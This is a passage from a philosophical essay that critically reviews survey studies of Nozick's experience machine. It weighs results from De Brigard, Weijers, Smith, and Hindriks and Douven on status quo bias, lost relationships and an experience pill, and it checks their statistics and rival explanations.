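The Monaco version is weaker evidence than it looks, because De Brigard didn't tell students that the artist's life felt better. A student with close friends and a happy family could reasonably doubt that money would make up for losing them.

Weijers (2019) suggests in *There's No Place Like Home* that some students who read the plain neutral version may have assumed that their real life would be much like their present one, so leaving would hardly change the status quo. The second neutral version adds a sentence that rules this out. If people dislike change, more of them should stay in this version, and 59% did, compared with 46% in the plain one.

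The groups were too small for several of these comparisons to be informative. With 24 students in each, the percentages correspond to 13 who chose reality in the plain neutral version, 12 in the Monaco version and 3 in the prison version, so plain neutral and Monaco differ by one student. The 95% confidence interval for the plain neutral result is about 35% to 72%, so we can't say whether most students like these would leave. Chance could easily produce the 13-point difference between the two neutral versions, unless the second group was much larger than 24. The difference between prison and Monaco, the least surprising result in the study, is more secure, since chance alone would produce one that large only about 1% of the time.

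People often quote only the lowest of these figures. Buscicchi writes that the share choosing reality dropped to 13% when people imagined being already connected, but he doesn't mention that these students were told they would wake up in prison. In the other versions, between 41% and 54% chose reality. A reader who sees only the 13% will conclude that hardly anyone would leave the machine, even though about half of De Brigard's students were willing to give up the only life they had known for one they had been told nothing about.

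De Brigard did not test Nozick's original scenario, so *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* compares his prison version with Weijers's own test of that scenario. The prison version is useful here because the machine clearly offers a more pleasant life than reality, as it does in Nozick's original. In the prison version, 3 of De Brigard's 24 students chose reality over the machine, compared with 66 of 79 in Weijers's test. Weijers cautions that nobody can tell how much of this difference comes from the samples and other conditions. The prison version is also a poor match for Nozick's scenario in one respect, because Nozick's readers would be giving up an ordinary life rather than life in a maximum security prison.

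### A small model of the two choices

A simple model, which is only an illustration, helps to explain what a difference between the two versions could mean. For each person, let *v* be the value they place on living in reality, *p* the extra pleasure they expect from the machine, and *s* the pull of the life they are already living. We measure all three on the same scale. In Nozick's version, the present life is the real one, so a person refuses to enter if

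*v* − *p* + *s* > 0.

In the reversed version, the present life is in the machine, so the same person chooses to leave if

*v* − *p* − *s* > 0.

Suppose that Anna values reality at *v* = 5, the machine's extra pleasure at *p* = 4 and staying where she is at *s* = 3. She refuses to enter, because 5 − 4 + 3 = 4, but she also refuses to leave, because 5 − 4 − 3 = −2. Ben has *v* = 4, *p* = 5 and *s* = 3, and he gives the same two answers, with totals of 2 and −4. If *s* were zero, Anna would choose reality in both versions and Ben would choose the machine in both. If we know only that someone prefers to stay put, we can't tell whether they value reality more than the extra pleasure.

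In Weijers's test of Nozick's version, 84% chose reality, compared with 41% in De Brigard's second neutral version. Suppose the same people had answered both questions, each person's *v*, *p* and *s* had stayed the same, and nobody's *s* was below zero. Then 41% would have chosen reality from either starting point and 16% would have chosen the machine from either. The remaining 43% would have stayed wherever they started, like Anna and Ben.

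This 43-point gap would measure how many people's choices depend on the starting point, but not how strongly the starting point influences them. If many people were almost undecided between reality and pleasure, even a weak influence could produce a large gap.

Suppose that *v* − *p* follows a bell curve across the population and that *s* is the same for everyone. The two percentages then imply that *s* is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, and that about 65% of people would choose reality if neither life were their present one. The pull of the present life would therefore enlarge the majority for reality but not create it, which would count against the view that status quo bias explains Nozick's majority away.

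If people cared only about their own pleasure, *v* would be zero for everyone. They might still refuse to enter the machine if *s* was greater than *p*, but they would never leave it for a less pleasant life. The three students who chose prison seem to have done that. They are a small group, and they may have been curious, angry at the deception, or not taking the survey seriously. But their answers are hard to explain by a preference for pleasure or for the status quo. Even if *v* is greater than zero, a hedonist can reply that people value reality for reasons that have nothing to do with their own well-being.

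### Why the gap is not a clean estimate

The 43-point gap was not measured in a single group of people, because the two percentages come from different studies. Weijers's 79 participants were first-year students in marketing and philosophy classes, while De Brigard chose students with no background in philosophy. The gap also depends on which of De Brigard's versions we use. It shrinks to 30 points with the plain neutral version and grows to 71 with the prison version.

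The pleasures differ as well. Nozick's machine provides any experience you want. In De Brigard's vignette, the machine has so far provided the student's existing life, including its queues. The extra pleasure *p* is therefore large in Nozick's version but might be close to zero in the neutral reversals. With less pleasure to give up, people should be more willing to choose reality. If many stay anyway, the gap may underestimate how strongly people favor the life they already have.

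Other differences work in the opposite direction. People who refuse Nozick's machine sometimes worry that it will break down or that their families need them. In the reversed version, the machine has worked for a whole lifetime, apart from the mistake about who should be in it. Ross points out that people who leave it do not abandon anyone in the real world who depends on them. Reversing the scenario therefore changes the status quo but also removes some irrelevant reasons for choosing reality, so status quo bias need not explain all of any change in answers.

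A better study would randomly assign people to be asked whether they would enter or leave the same machine, with the same stated pleasures in both lives. Researchers could then attribute a difference in answers to the starting point with some confidence, but they would still have to find out whether people were being irrational or had good reason to keep what they had.

Even a perfect reversal would not produce an unbiased answer. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that De Brigard's reversal makes status quo bias favour the machine instead of reality. De Brigard can still argue that status quo bias may explain the refusals, since a reversal tests whether the starting point matters. But Rowland's point defeats the further conclusion, which people sometimes draw, that most of us don't really care about reality. If the 84% who choose reality in Nozick's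 version are partly following the status quo, so are the 59% who choose the machine in De Brigard's. Those who leave the machine do so despite the bias, so their choice is better evidence that they value reality than a refusal to enter would be.

Rowland also has an explanation for why 87% stayed when reality was prison but only 50% did when it was Monaco. On this view, many people think pleasure and reality are both good for us but pleasure counts for more, so they will accept an illusion to escape misery but are less keen on one if real life is pleasant too.

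This view is sensible and compatible with the results, but the results don't favour it over hedonism, because a hedonist would also expect more people to avoid prison than Monaco. Valuing both pleasure and reality also doesn't explain why half of the students turned down Monaco, which seems to offer both. We need to explain that by something else the students did not want to lose.

### What people lose by leaving

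In *Can We Test the Experience Machine?* (2011), the philosopher Basil Smith argued that De Brigard's students were not irrationally attached to the status quo, because they would lose their relationships and familiar surroundings by leaving the machine, and it is rational to hold on to things you value.

Weijers finds that this explanation fits all of De Brigard's versions. The prisoner would lose both pleasure and friends. The artist would gain pleasure but still lose friends, so it is not surprising that half of the students stayed. In the second neutral version, the warning that real life is completely different makes it clear that the old relationships will end. Status quo bias would produce the same pattern, so De Brigard's results don't show which explanation is correct.

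Smith tried to separate them with two reversed scenarios. In the first, "Pretend Neutral", people who return to reality have to start afresh, making new friends and getting used to a new place. In the second, someone has recreated everyone and everything they know in reality, so life continues exactly as before. Smith gave "Pretend Neutral" to people from various backgrounds in two countries, and 71% chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59% in De Brigard's second neutral version. Weijers thinks Smith's extra emphasis on starting afresh may account for most of the difference.

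Weijers accepts that the loss of relationships may make status quo bias look significantly larger in De Brigard's results than it is, but he maintains that the bias would still have a non-negligible influence after we allowed for this. He may be right, given how often the bias turns up elsewhere, but Smith's pair of scenarios can't show whether he is. When someone recreates your whole life in reality, you lose no relationships, but you also experience no change. If people are more willing to leave in that scenario, the result fits both Smith's explanation, that they no longer have anything to lose, and De Brigard's, that they no longer have a change to fear.

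The recreated world raises another difficulty, which Weijers (2018) calls the "freebie problem" in *Experience Machine Experiments*. People lose nothing by choosing reality, so even a very slight preference for it is enough to make them leave. Their answers would not show whether they would give up anything for it.

Smith's explanation defends people who stay in the machine against the charge of irrationality, but it gives much less support to Nozick's conclusion. In De Brigard's vignette, the visitor says that every friend the students have ever had is the product of a computer program. A student who stays for those friends wants to keep experiencing them and is willing to give up contact with reality to do so, a choice that a mental state theorist could welcome.

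In Nozick's original version, however, the friends you would leave behind are real, and wanting to keep them is close to what he meant by wanting contact with reality.

In the model, part of *s* in Nozick's version may therefore belong in *v*, and the pull of the present life need not be equally strong in both directions. Nozick also doesn't make clear whether the machine would let you keep experiencing your existing relationships. Weijers later examined this ambiguity by varying what happens to people's families.

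### Whether surveys can test the choice at all

Smith also objected that De Brigard's groups were too small, that the participants were all students, and that De Brigard gave too little information about the procedure. Smith is clearly right about the group size, since the results for the Monaco and plain neutral versions differed by one student.

In reply to the complaint about students, Weijers notes that Smith's own, more varied sample gave a fairly similar result, 71% against 59%, which is some evidence that students are not unusual. Buscicchi replies that the surveys are meant to challenge how philosophers have used intuitions about the machine, not to discover what humanity thinks. Student samples are enough for that purpose, because if the starting point changes students' answers, it may affect philosophers' answers too. But estimating how many people would leave the machine does require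 a representative sample.

Smith's most general objection is that no survey of this kind can work. He argues that a student ticking a box cannot adopt the state of mind of someone who really has to decide whether to leave the machine, with the fear and longing that such an enormous choice would bring. Weijers answered him in *We can test the experience machine* (2012), and Smith responded in *Affect, rationality, and the experience machine* (2012).

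Buscicchi thinks the student's detachment may be an advantage, since we want a considered judgement about what is good for people, not a prediction of what they would do in a panic. This is a good reply if the survey asks for such a judgement. But De Brigard asked students what they would choose, and a student might choose to stay connected while believing that real life would be better for her.

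Defenders of Nozick can't use Smith's objection to dismiss the students' answers while still relying on the refusal of Nozick's readers to plug in. If people can't put themselves in the position of someone offered the machine, then those readers can't either, and their refusal is no better as evidence than the students' answers.

Fifteen years later, De Brigard (2025) again uses the inverted scenario in *Reality Doesn't Matter* to argue that psychological biases influence people's choices, and names risk aversion alongside status quo bias. The two differ, since a cautious person may have no special liking for their present life and still prefer it to one they know nothing about. The present life is the familiar one in both Nozick's version and De Brigard's, so caution favours staying out of the machine in the first and remaining in it in the second. Caution can also be reasonable when the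 alternative is completely unknown.

The chapter also discusses virtual environments such as Second Life, an online world whose users find meaning and fulfilment in simulated experiences. A simulated setting can therefore be part of a life that people value. But these users know that the setting is virtual, meet other real people there, and can log out, so they do not give up contact with reality as Nozick's machine requires. The 2010 survey does not fully support the chapter's title, since about half of the students who were told nothing about their real lives chose to return to them.

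## Choosing for a stranger, and the reasons people give

De Brigard's reversal makes the machine, rather than reality, the familiar option. Dan Weijers looked for a version in which neither life is more familiar. He asked students to choose for a stranger named Boris, who has already spent half his life in a machine. About 55% chose the machine for him, compared with 16% of the students who read Nozick's version and chose for themselves. Weijers changed Nozick's version into this one in several steps, and most of the increase came before the step that split Boris's life evenly between the machine and reality.

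### Seven vignettes

Weijers first argued for status quo bias in an earlier paper, without a survey. In its scenario, you are at a conference on the experience machine when someone tells you that you are in one. A blue pill takes you to reality, and a red pill takes you back to the machine with no memory of having left. You take the blue pill and find a world much like your own, only duller. Nearly all your friends and family are in machines or don't exist, and your father is not the person you know as Dad. Weijers reported that far more people chose the machine here than in Nozick's case, but based this on an impression from presenting the two cases rather than a count.

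Part of that argument assumes what is in dispute. Weijers called it irrational to prefer real family ties to simulated ones that feel the same or better. But Nozick's followers think real ties are better for us even if we can't feel the difference.

Weijers's surveys provide better evidence. On 15 August 2012, he handed out questionnaires in four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy. Each student answered one of seven vignettes by ticking one of two options and briefly explaining the choice. Weijers left out anyone who had answered an earlier version, and he found no significant difference between the philosophy and marketing students.

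Four of the vignettes form a series:

| Version | What changes | Purpose of the change | Chose the machine | p-value against the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's | Nothing (the 1974 scenario) | Baseline | 16% (13 of 79) | |
| Self | A permanent place in a machine you have already tried | To reduce irrelevant worries | About 34% | 0.008 |
| Stranger | Boris gets the offer instead of you | To detach the choice from your own life | About 52% | 0.015 |
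| Half-and-half | Boris has spent half his life in a machine | To leave Boris without a status quo | 55% (42 of 77) | 0.457 |

The percentages for Self and Stranger are estimates calculated from the p-values, assuming that about 80 students answered each version. Rowland says the half-and-half group had 82 students, but the exact figure he reports, 54.5%, matches 42 students out of 77 and no whole number of students out of 82.

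The p-values come from Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Weijers used the one-tailed form, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The more cautious two-tailed form would roughly double his p-values, but those for the first two steps would still be below the usual threshold of 0.05.

In Weijers's own vignettes, you have tried the machine before. While inside, you had no idea that you were in a machine. You felt as if you were making your own decisions and striving for your goals, although you weren't really doing either, and your experiences were vastly more enjoyable and varied. You therefore remember the machine working instead of having only a promise that it works, much as Hewitt recommended. You would also stay in the machine permanently, rather than waking up in a tank every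 two years.

In the half-and-half version, Boris has just discovered that someone has been switching him between reality and a machine all his life. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He must now choose one for the rest of his life. Whichever he chooses, he will forget the choice, believe that he is in reality and live equally long. Students read that his life will be very different from their own. They are to assume that the machine works perfectly, ignore the effects on his family, friends and society, and judge what is the best thing for Boris to do "for himself".

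The last two words make this question a better test of theories of well-being than Nozick's. A student can think it noble to live in reality and still answer that the machine would be better for Boris. But if other versions ask less clearly about the chooser's own good, some of the difference in answers may come from the question rather than from bias.

### Which step moved the answers

The share choosing the machine rose by about 18 percentage points when Weijers replaced Nozick's scenario with his own Self scenario, and by about 18 more when he asked people to choose for a stranger instead of themselves. Dividing the stranger's life between the machine and reality added only about two points. This is some evidence against the view that status quo bias explains most of the shift, because the last change addresses the status quo most directly.

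Weijers says the p-value of 0.457 makes us nearly 55% confident that the difference is not due to chance, which is a common misreading. It means that if dividing Boris's life had no effect, a difference at least this large in the expected direction would still turn up about 46% of the time. The result is therefore practically no evidence of an effect, though a modest effect could easily go undetected in a group of this size.

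An earlier run suggested a larger effect. In 2011, Weijers gave similar vignettes to first-year philosophy and business students at Victoria University of Wellington. In the half-and-half version, 75 of 124 students (60%) chose the machine, compared with 45 of 93 (48%) in the plain Stranger version (one-tailed p = 0.051). Averaging the two runs gives an effect of about eight percentage points, with a margin of error of about ten. Status quo bias may matter here, but these results don't establish it.

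Later summaries can give a different impression. In Weijers's 2018 slides, the steps are 16, 12 and 12 points, and neutralising the status quo accounts for the last 12 (p = 0.025). Anyone who sees only the slides will think dividing Boris's life had a clear effect, but the 2012 survey did not find one.

The two runs also differed in that the 2011 vignettes said you still made autonomous decisions in the machine, while the 2012 ones said only that it felt that way. One of Nozick's reasons for refusing was that we want to do things, not just feel as if we were doing them, so we might expect fewer students to have chosen the machine in 2012. The share who chose it fell from 60% to 55% in the half-and-half version but seems to have risen slightly in the plain one. This is a weak test because different students answered each year, but it gives no sign that losing real agency mattered much to them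 when they chose for Boris.

The first step, from Nozick's scenario to Self, changed many details at once, so we can't tell from people's choices alone whether the remembered trial, the permanent place or some other detail persuaded them. Weijers turned to their written explanations to find out.

### Why students refused Nozick's machine

Weijers sorted the main reason each student gave. According to Buscicchi, Weijers found imaginative resistance in 34% of those who refused Nozick's machine. Some of these students worried that the machine would malfunction or fail to provide the promised bliss. Weijers also counted some who misjudged what life in the machine would be like, since experiences there would still seem unpredictable and surprising.

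Another 10% added features to the scenario or exaggerated those it has, which Weijers called overactive imagination. A further 9% said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing". Some students also said they had responsibilities to others, although Nozick says other people can plug in too. Eight of the 66 students who refused gave no informative reason.

The complaint about the breaks every two years is based on a correct reading of the 1974 scenario. Buscicchi points out that a hedonist should count the misery these breaks cause, though that misery has no bearing on the value of reality.

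Nozick's attempt to remove duties to others may even have backfired, Weijers suggests, because a reader who hears that the whole family can plug in may feel responsible for forcing a risky decision on all of them. He would prefer a plain instruction to ignore obligations, though he doubts that we could keep them out of our intuitive judgements. On his account, these judgements come from fast, unconscious comparisons with past experience. We have only used machines that can fail, such as computers that crash, so a scenario about a perfect machine still reminds us of imperfect ones.

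Even so, irrelevant reasons alone don't explain the majority for reality. If we drop every student whose main reason was imaginative resistance, overactive imagination or the two-year breaks, along with everyone who gave no informative reason, about 25 refusals remain, against 13 students who chose the machine. About two-thirds therefore still prefer reality. This is close to the estimated result for Self, in which Weijers tried to prevent such worries instead of discarding the people who had them. Also excluding students who mainly cited duties to others would shrink the majority further. However, the calculation is biased toward the machine, because it keeps everyone who chose it, whatever their reasons.

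### Is "unnatural" a mistake?

Weijers's category of overactive imagination includes students who refused because "the machine seems scary or unnatural". Buscicchi objects that it is unfair to treat this answer as a distortion, because the machine's artificiality is one of Nozick's main reasons for not plugging in.

The objection holds for "unnatural" but not for "scary". Nozick complained that the machine limits us to a human-made world, and a student who calls such a life unnatural may mean the same thing. A student who is scared may just be picturing needles, or *The Matrix*, a film in which machines have enslaved humanity. Buscicchi agrees that fear of technology probably influences some answers, and he notes that the film also brings in a wish not to be exploited, which has nothing to do with Nozick's question.

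But "unnatural" is ambiguous too. It could mean cut off from reality, or just artificial, as when people call food additives unnatural. To separate the two meanings, we could ask the student about someone who falls into a blissful natural dream that lasts for the rest of their life. If that seemed just as bad, the objection would be to the illusion and not to the technology.

Reclassifying these answers would hardly change the overall results, because the category contains only six or seven students. The disagreement matters more as an example of how coding depends on theory. A researcher has to decide which reasons are relevant before calling the others distortions, and a hedonist and a follower of Nozick will decide differently.

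### Can we trust the reasons people state?

Weijers shares Hewitt's worry that people may be guessing at their own reasons. Someone who felt uneasy about losing her present life might write that the machine could break, because that sounds more sensible.

Weijers replies first that the stated reasons match those philosophers had predicted would affect people's judgements. He adds that some students who made up an irrelevant reason may be offset by others who were influenced by one but couldn't put it into words. The first reply is weaker than it looks, because the reasons philosophers find natural to predict are also natural for a student to invent. The second is only a possibility, since we have no reason to expect the two errors to be equally common. Weijers seems to recognise this, because he tells readers who distrust the explanations to rely on his main argument about biases instead.

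It is sensible to test people's stated reasons by changing the scenario. If fear of breakdown makes people refuse, then fewer should refuse when they have good reason to trust the machine, whatever they write on the form. The same test applies to people who say they refused because the machine isn't real. Their explanation is no more reliable than anyone else's, so a critic of hedonism can't accept it without question while dismissing the students who mention breakdowns.

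Changing the vignette also creates problems. Cullen argues in *Survey-Driven Romanticism* (2009) that researchers can't simply infer people's intuitions from their survey answers, partly because participants interpret a survey as they would a conversation. Weijers's students read that the machine is vastly more enjoyable and that they should ignore its effects on other people. Some may have concluded that the researcher wanted them to compare enjoyment, since the vignette gave them little else to compare.

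Weijers also considered dropping the machines and asking people whether an event they never experience can make their lives better or worse. In his experience, people without philosophical training answer confidently and then contradict themselves when he asks about insults made behind their backs that never affect them. A concrete case gives people something to think about, though they may not think about the intended feature.

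### Are we less biased about strangers?

Weijers's series depends heavily on the step from Self to Stranger. The step assumes, as Buscicchi explains it, that we choose more rationally when we are more detached from the person we are choosing for. A student is not attached to Boris's present life and so has no reason to cling to it. If this is right, the roughly 18-point rise in the share choosing the machine for Boris shows how much attachment to our own lives distorts our choices for ourselves.

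But detachment can also make us overlook things, because we often care less about a stranger's ideals than about our own and may settle for wanting the stranger to be comfortable. A student might care very much that her own friends are real, but consider only that Boris is happier in the machine. Her answer would then be less biased towards the status quo, but also less sensitive to something that matters.

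Nozick's case of the deceived children suggests that detachment may explain the answers about Boris. Parents also choose for someone else when they consider what life they want for a child, yet Nozick expected few of them to be satisfied with happiness that depends on lies. If detachment alone explained the answers about Boris, people should choose the machine less often for their own child than for a stranger, because they are more attached to the child. But we would expect the same result if people thought harder about what is good for someone they love.

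Weijers wrote two more vignettes, one about a cousin and one about a friend to whom the student would never reveal their opinion. These vary how close the student is to the person choosing, but they can't separate attachment from concern as explanations, because both increase with closeness.

Students may also have been guessing at what Boris wants. They know their own wishes fairly well, but they weren't told whether Boris cares about truth or achievement. They were told how enjoyable the machine is, and almost everyone likes enjoyment, so the machine is the safer guess. A desire-satisfaction theorist could recommend the machine for that reason and still think that reality matters for people who want it.

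Researchers could test this by telling some participants that Boris cares about real friendship as much as they do. If most of them then chose reality for him, the original answers would have reflected a guess about his tastes. If the answers stayed the same, Weijers's explanation would look stronger.

Smith's point about lost relationships applies here too. In the Self version, the student would leave real friends behind, but in the Stranger version, the student doesn't know the friends Boris would leave. In his 2019 slides, Weijers accepts that a rational wish to avoid such losses could explain both his own results and De Brigard's. The gap between Self and Stranger therefore need not reflect a bias.

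Asking about a stranger still has some use, because hedonism and the view that contact with reality is good for people in itself are both claims about what is good for anyone. If students valued reality in their own lives but not in Boris's, they would seem to be expressing a personal ideal rather than a belief about well-being. But when Rowland changed the vignette so that both lives were equally pleasant, more than 90% chose reality for Boris, so people do seem to care about a stranger's contact with reality, at least when he loses no pleasure by it.

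### What an even split can show

Weijers argues that anyone who uses an experience machine to judge mental state theories should use the half-and-half version, because it is relatively free of bias. He concludes that people's answers to it are not strong evidence for or against those theories. He admits that he may have accidentally introduced new biases.

He is right to be cautious about the result. With 77 students, the margin of error around 55% is about 11 points either way, and if each student had tossed a fair coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time. The data don't support calling the result even a small majority for the machine. The difference from Nozick's version is much better supported, at about 38 points with a margin of error of about 14.

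Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, make the stronger claim that, when researchers use "clean" scenarios, it is false that the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality. This is true of the half-and-half version, but that version is clean only if choosing for a stranger removes a bias rather than a legitimate concern. In the Self version, about two-thirds still seem to have chosen reality.

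The half-and-half version also favours the machine for a reason unrelated to the status quo. Nozick asked his readers to compare the machine with an ordinary life, but Boris has had nearly all his worst experiences in reality and can expect more of them there. As Rowland points out, the students who chose the machine for Boris may therefore value reality but give more weight to pleasure. This may help explain why only 45% chose reality for him, when the simple model of Nozick's version and De Brigard's suggested that about 65% would if neither life were the present one.

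A choice of reality is therefore more informative than a choice of the machine. Hedonists, people who value both pleasure and reality, and people who were guessing at Boris's tastes could all choose the machine for him. A hedonist's choice of reality would be much harder to explain, since in the vignette the machine is far more enjoyable and works perfectly, and the only question is what is better for Boris himself. Yet 35 of the 77 students chose reality, even though Weijers designed this version to be fair to hedonism. Some of them may have ignored the instructions, as many of those who read Nozick's version did, and even a sincere judgement could be mistaken, but hedonists still have to explain these answers.

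## Changing what is lost and how the pleasure is delivered

Anyone who enters Nozick's machine leaves the people they love, stops perceiving the world around them, and spends the rest of their life in a tank. When someone refuses to enter, we can't tell which of these put them off. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers tested versions of the offer that varied what happens to a person's family and friends, replaced the tank with a pill, or took away everything in the machine except pleasure.

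### Losing family and friends

Smith had suggested that people who choose to stay in a machine may want to preserve their relationships rather than the status quo. At a workshop in October 2018, Weijers presented two surveys that test this idea. He recruited adults in the United States with at least a high school education through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. He paid them a living wage and checked that they were attentive.

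In the first survey, it is 2062 and you are riding a "hovertube" to town while you decide whether to accept a permanent place in an experience machine. As in Weijers's student surveys, you have tried the machine and remember it as vastly more enjoyable than real life. You were also free of illness and disability while inside. Each machine serves one person, so you would never meet a real person again, only "enhanced versions" of your favourite people and some amazing new ones. If you refuse, you will not get another offer. Weijers asked participants to ignore the effects on everyone else and choose what was best for themselves. Of the 140 participants, 42% said they should accept.

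Weijers called this vignette basically a clean version of Nozick's, and he thought such a high share was bad news for people who use the machine against hedonism. The survey doesn't show a large majority for reality. If each participant had tossed a coin, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The vignette doesn't meet the standard for a clean one that Weijers set in his student surveys, because participants' present life is still the real one. But this should make people more reluctant to enter, which strengthens his point.

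He then gave 101 people a second version, which added that all your family, friends and dependants have decided to enter machines of their own. You will have no further contact with them whatever you choose, but in your machine you would experience being with enhanced versions of them. In this version, 68% said they should accept, an increase of 26 percentage points with a margin of error of about 12.

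When family and friends stay in the real world, a participant can keep them by refusing to plug in. If family and friends have already entered their own machines, refusing won't bring them back, so anyone who still chooses reality must have some other reason, such as wanting to know the truth, achieve something real, or make new, real friends.

### Is half of reality's appeal other people?

The share choosing reality fell from 58% to 32%. Weijers concluded that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, but the percentages measure how many people changed their choice, not how much anyone values their relationships.

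Suppose Mia rates her real life at 12, with 3 of those points depending on her family and friends, and rates life in the machine at 10. She refuses to plug in while her family and friends are still in the real world, but accepts once they are gone, because she then rates her real life at only 9. If everyone were like Mia, the share choosing reality would fall from 100% to zero, although relationships made up only a quarter of reality's value. If everyone rated the machine at 5 instead, nobody would change their answer, although relationships would matter just as much.

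If we assume that people's preferences follow a bell curve, as in the simple model of Nozick's and De Brigard's versions, we can roughly estimate that losing family and friends shifts the curve by about 0.7 standard deviations. In that model, the preference for one's present life was about 0.6 standard deviations. The two estimates come from very different samples, but they make it plausible that much of what looked like status quo bias was a wish to keep one's relationships. Weijers raised the possibility that relationships explain most or all of it.

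Even so, we can't attribute the whole 26 points to the value of real relationships. A person who stays behind after everyone they love has gone will be lonely, at least for a while, so someone who cared only about pleasure would also have a stronger reason to enter. Nozick's followers and hedonists would both expect this shift.

The new version also includes an implicit recommendation, since you may conclude that the machine is a good choice if everyone you trust has chosen it, including your most cautious relatives. This version could also remove a sense of duty, which people find hard to ignore even when instructed to. Buscicchi quotes philosophers from a 2018 study by Löhr who refused the machine with answers such as "I cannot ignore my husband and son". He treats these answers as moral concerns that participants should have set aside. But they could equally well come from someone who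 thinks that losing her husband and son would be terrible for *her*, and Nozick's question is about exactly that kind of concern.

Researchers could remove the recommendation by saying, for example, that your family and friends have left for a distant planet and can never contact you again. You would lose the same people, but their departure wouldn't be evidence about the machine. A shared machine would test the opposite case, in which you keep your real companions and lose the rest of reality. Nozick thought this less objectionable than being alone with an illusion, but still objectionable. If most people accepted a shared machine and refused a solitary one, real company would seem to matter more to them than real surroundings.

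About a third of participants still chose reality after everyone they knew had gone, even though the machine offered them far more pleasure and a convincing experience of being with the people they missed. Some may have preferred the familiar or looked forward to making new friends. But hedonists can't explain these refusals by the wish to stay with loved ones, which seemed one of the most natural explanations.

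### Who would accept

Weijers also looked for differences between participants who would enter the machine and those who would not. He asked about their personality, happiness, health, relationships, politics, religion and familiarity with technology, then used logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic was related to the odds of choosing to enter.

In the first survey, three characteristics predicted that a person would accept the machine: interest in virtual reality, depression during the past week, and closed-mindedness. If someone with a 50% chance of refusing were one point more interested in virtual reality on a seven-point scale, her chance of refusing would fall to about 39%. If instead she had felt depressed one step more often, it would fall to about 37%.

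The result for closed-mindedness is surprising because one might expect closed-minded people to be wary of a strange new machine. The scale's items are about disliking questions with many possible answers, feeling irritated when one person disagrees with a group, and forming views without consulting others. Weijers wondered whether it really measures a headstrong preference for simplicity and certainty.

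The link with depression is easier to understand, because a depressed person gives up less pleasure by leaving the real world. Buscicchi thinks people with chronic depression or pain can reasonably want to plug in, and doubts that anyone can weigh pleasure against reality without considering how their own life is going. This is compatible with hedonism, but also with Rowland's view that people value both pleasure and reality.

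People interested in virtual reality may trust the technology more, or they may mind illusion less. Buscicchi suggests that as virtual reality becomes more familiar, fear of technology may influence fewer people, and that most people might one day no longer choose reality. Weijers's result fits this suggestion but doesn't test it, because people who already dislike illusions may avoid virtual reality for that reason.

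All these findings are tentative. Weijers described the analysis as "fishing" and noted that he had not corrected for the number of characteristics he examined. When a researcher tests many unrelated characteristics, some will seem to predict the answer by chance. Weijers measured at least 14, counting only personality traits, measures of well-being and attitudes to certainty. The simplest correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, would require a p-value below about 0.004. The strongest result, for virtual reality, had a p-value of 0.005 and would not meet that threshold.

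In the second survey, neither interest in virtual reality nor depression clearly predicted the answer. Weijers took this to mean that once people think about losing their relationships, hardly anything else matters to them. That may be true, but both estimates were in the same direction as in the first survey, and the differences between the surveys could be due to chance. A sample of 101 people is too small to distinguish a weak effect from none.

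The strangest result was that, in both surveys, people who reported more supportive and rewarding relationships were *more* willing to enter, after Weijers controlled for their other answers about well-being. This makes some sense when family and friends have already left, because a person with wonderful friends has the most to gain from convincing copies. It is harder to explain when the real friends are still there. In the first survey, however, people who were flourishing overall were less willing to enter. People with good friends usually also feel that life has a purpose, and samples this small can't reliably separate the two effects.

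### A pill instead of a tank

The tank and electrodes may put off people who would otherwise accept the pleasure. In *Nozick’s experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) tested this by comparing the machine with less artificial and less disruptive ways of making life better.

In the machine vignette, your experiences for the rest of your life will be "almost exclusively pleasurable", but you will float permanently in a tank without being aware of it. 29% of participants accepted. In another vignette, you get the same pleasure from an "experience pill" that you take every day for life and that does no long-term harm to your health, and 53% accepted.

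Buscicchi objects that the pill and the machine involve different choices. Like cocaine or amphetamines, the pill changes how a person feels, but it doesn't replace the world with a simulation. The person who takes it can still see real friends and write a real novel. In his view, the pill makes us choose between pleasure and having feelings that fit the situation, whereas the machine makes us choose between pleasure and reality.

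He is right that we can't attribute the extra 24 percentage points to people who disliked the tank but didn't mind losing reality, because the pill removes the illusion as well as the electrodes. Many who accept it may care a great deal about reality and believe they can keep it while getting the pleasure.

The refusals are harder for hedonists to explain. Almost half of the participants turned down a lifetime of pleasure that they could have had without losing their friends, their work or their knowledge of the world. If people refused the machine only because they wanted contact with reality, nearly all of the participants should have taken the pill, so many of them must have had another reason to refuse.

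Perhaps they didn't believe that a pill could be so powerful and have no side effects. They might also have worried, sensibly, that someone who enjoys everything may not bother to see a doctor about a lump or leave an abusive partner. The vignette rules out harm from the pill itself, but not harm from being pleased when there is good reason to be unhappy. A hedonist could refuse the pill because the person might die early from such harm.

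People may also want their feelings to fit what happens to them. If you took the pill and then went to your best friend's funeral, you would know that she was dead and still enjoy the afternoon. Nozick later counted responding to the world as part of being connected with reality, so on that account you would lose some contact with reality by taking the pill. He had already observed in 1974 that some people regard psychoactive drugs as small experience machines. The experience pill is therefore more relevant to his argument than Buscicchi suggests, although it tests only one part of what Nozick valued.

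Drugs can also make people's feelings fit their lives better. Philosophy Now's *The Experience Machine and Psychiatric Drugs* considers the worry that someone who takes medication to feel happier is entering "a pharmacological experience machine". It describes Tony, a talented photographer whose family, friends and colleagues care about him. We would expect him to be happy. If a man like Tony felt miserable, a drug that let him enjoy his work and friends would bring his feelings closer to the facts of his life. Participants who thought of antidepressants may have accepted the experience pill for this reason, while others who thought of cocaine refused it.

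Researchers could ask Buscicchi's question more directly by offering people a choice between two simulated lives with the same events. In one, the person's feelings suit what seems to be happening, and in the other, everything feels wonderful. Neither life has more contact with reality, so a preference for the first would show that people care about fitting feelings for some reason other than contact with reality.

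Hindriks and Douven also offered people a pill that improves their overall functioning, much like Nozick's transformation machine, which makes you braver or wittier. This pill and the experience pill are both artificial, so anyone who would take only the functioning pill can't be objecting simply to changing themselves with a drug. They may want their happiness to come from doing well, rather than from just feeling as if they were.

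### When the alternative is misery

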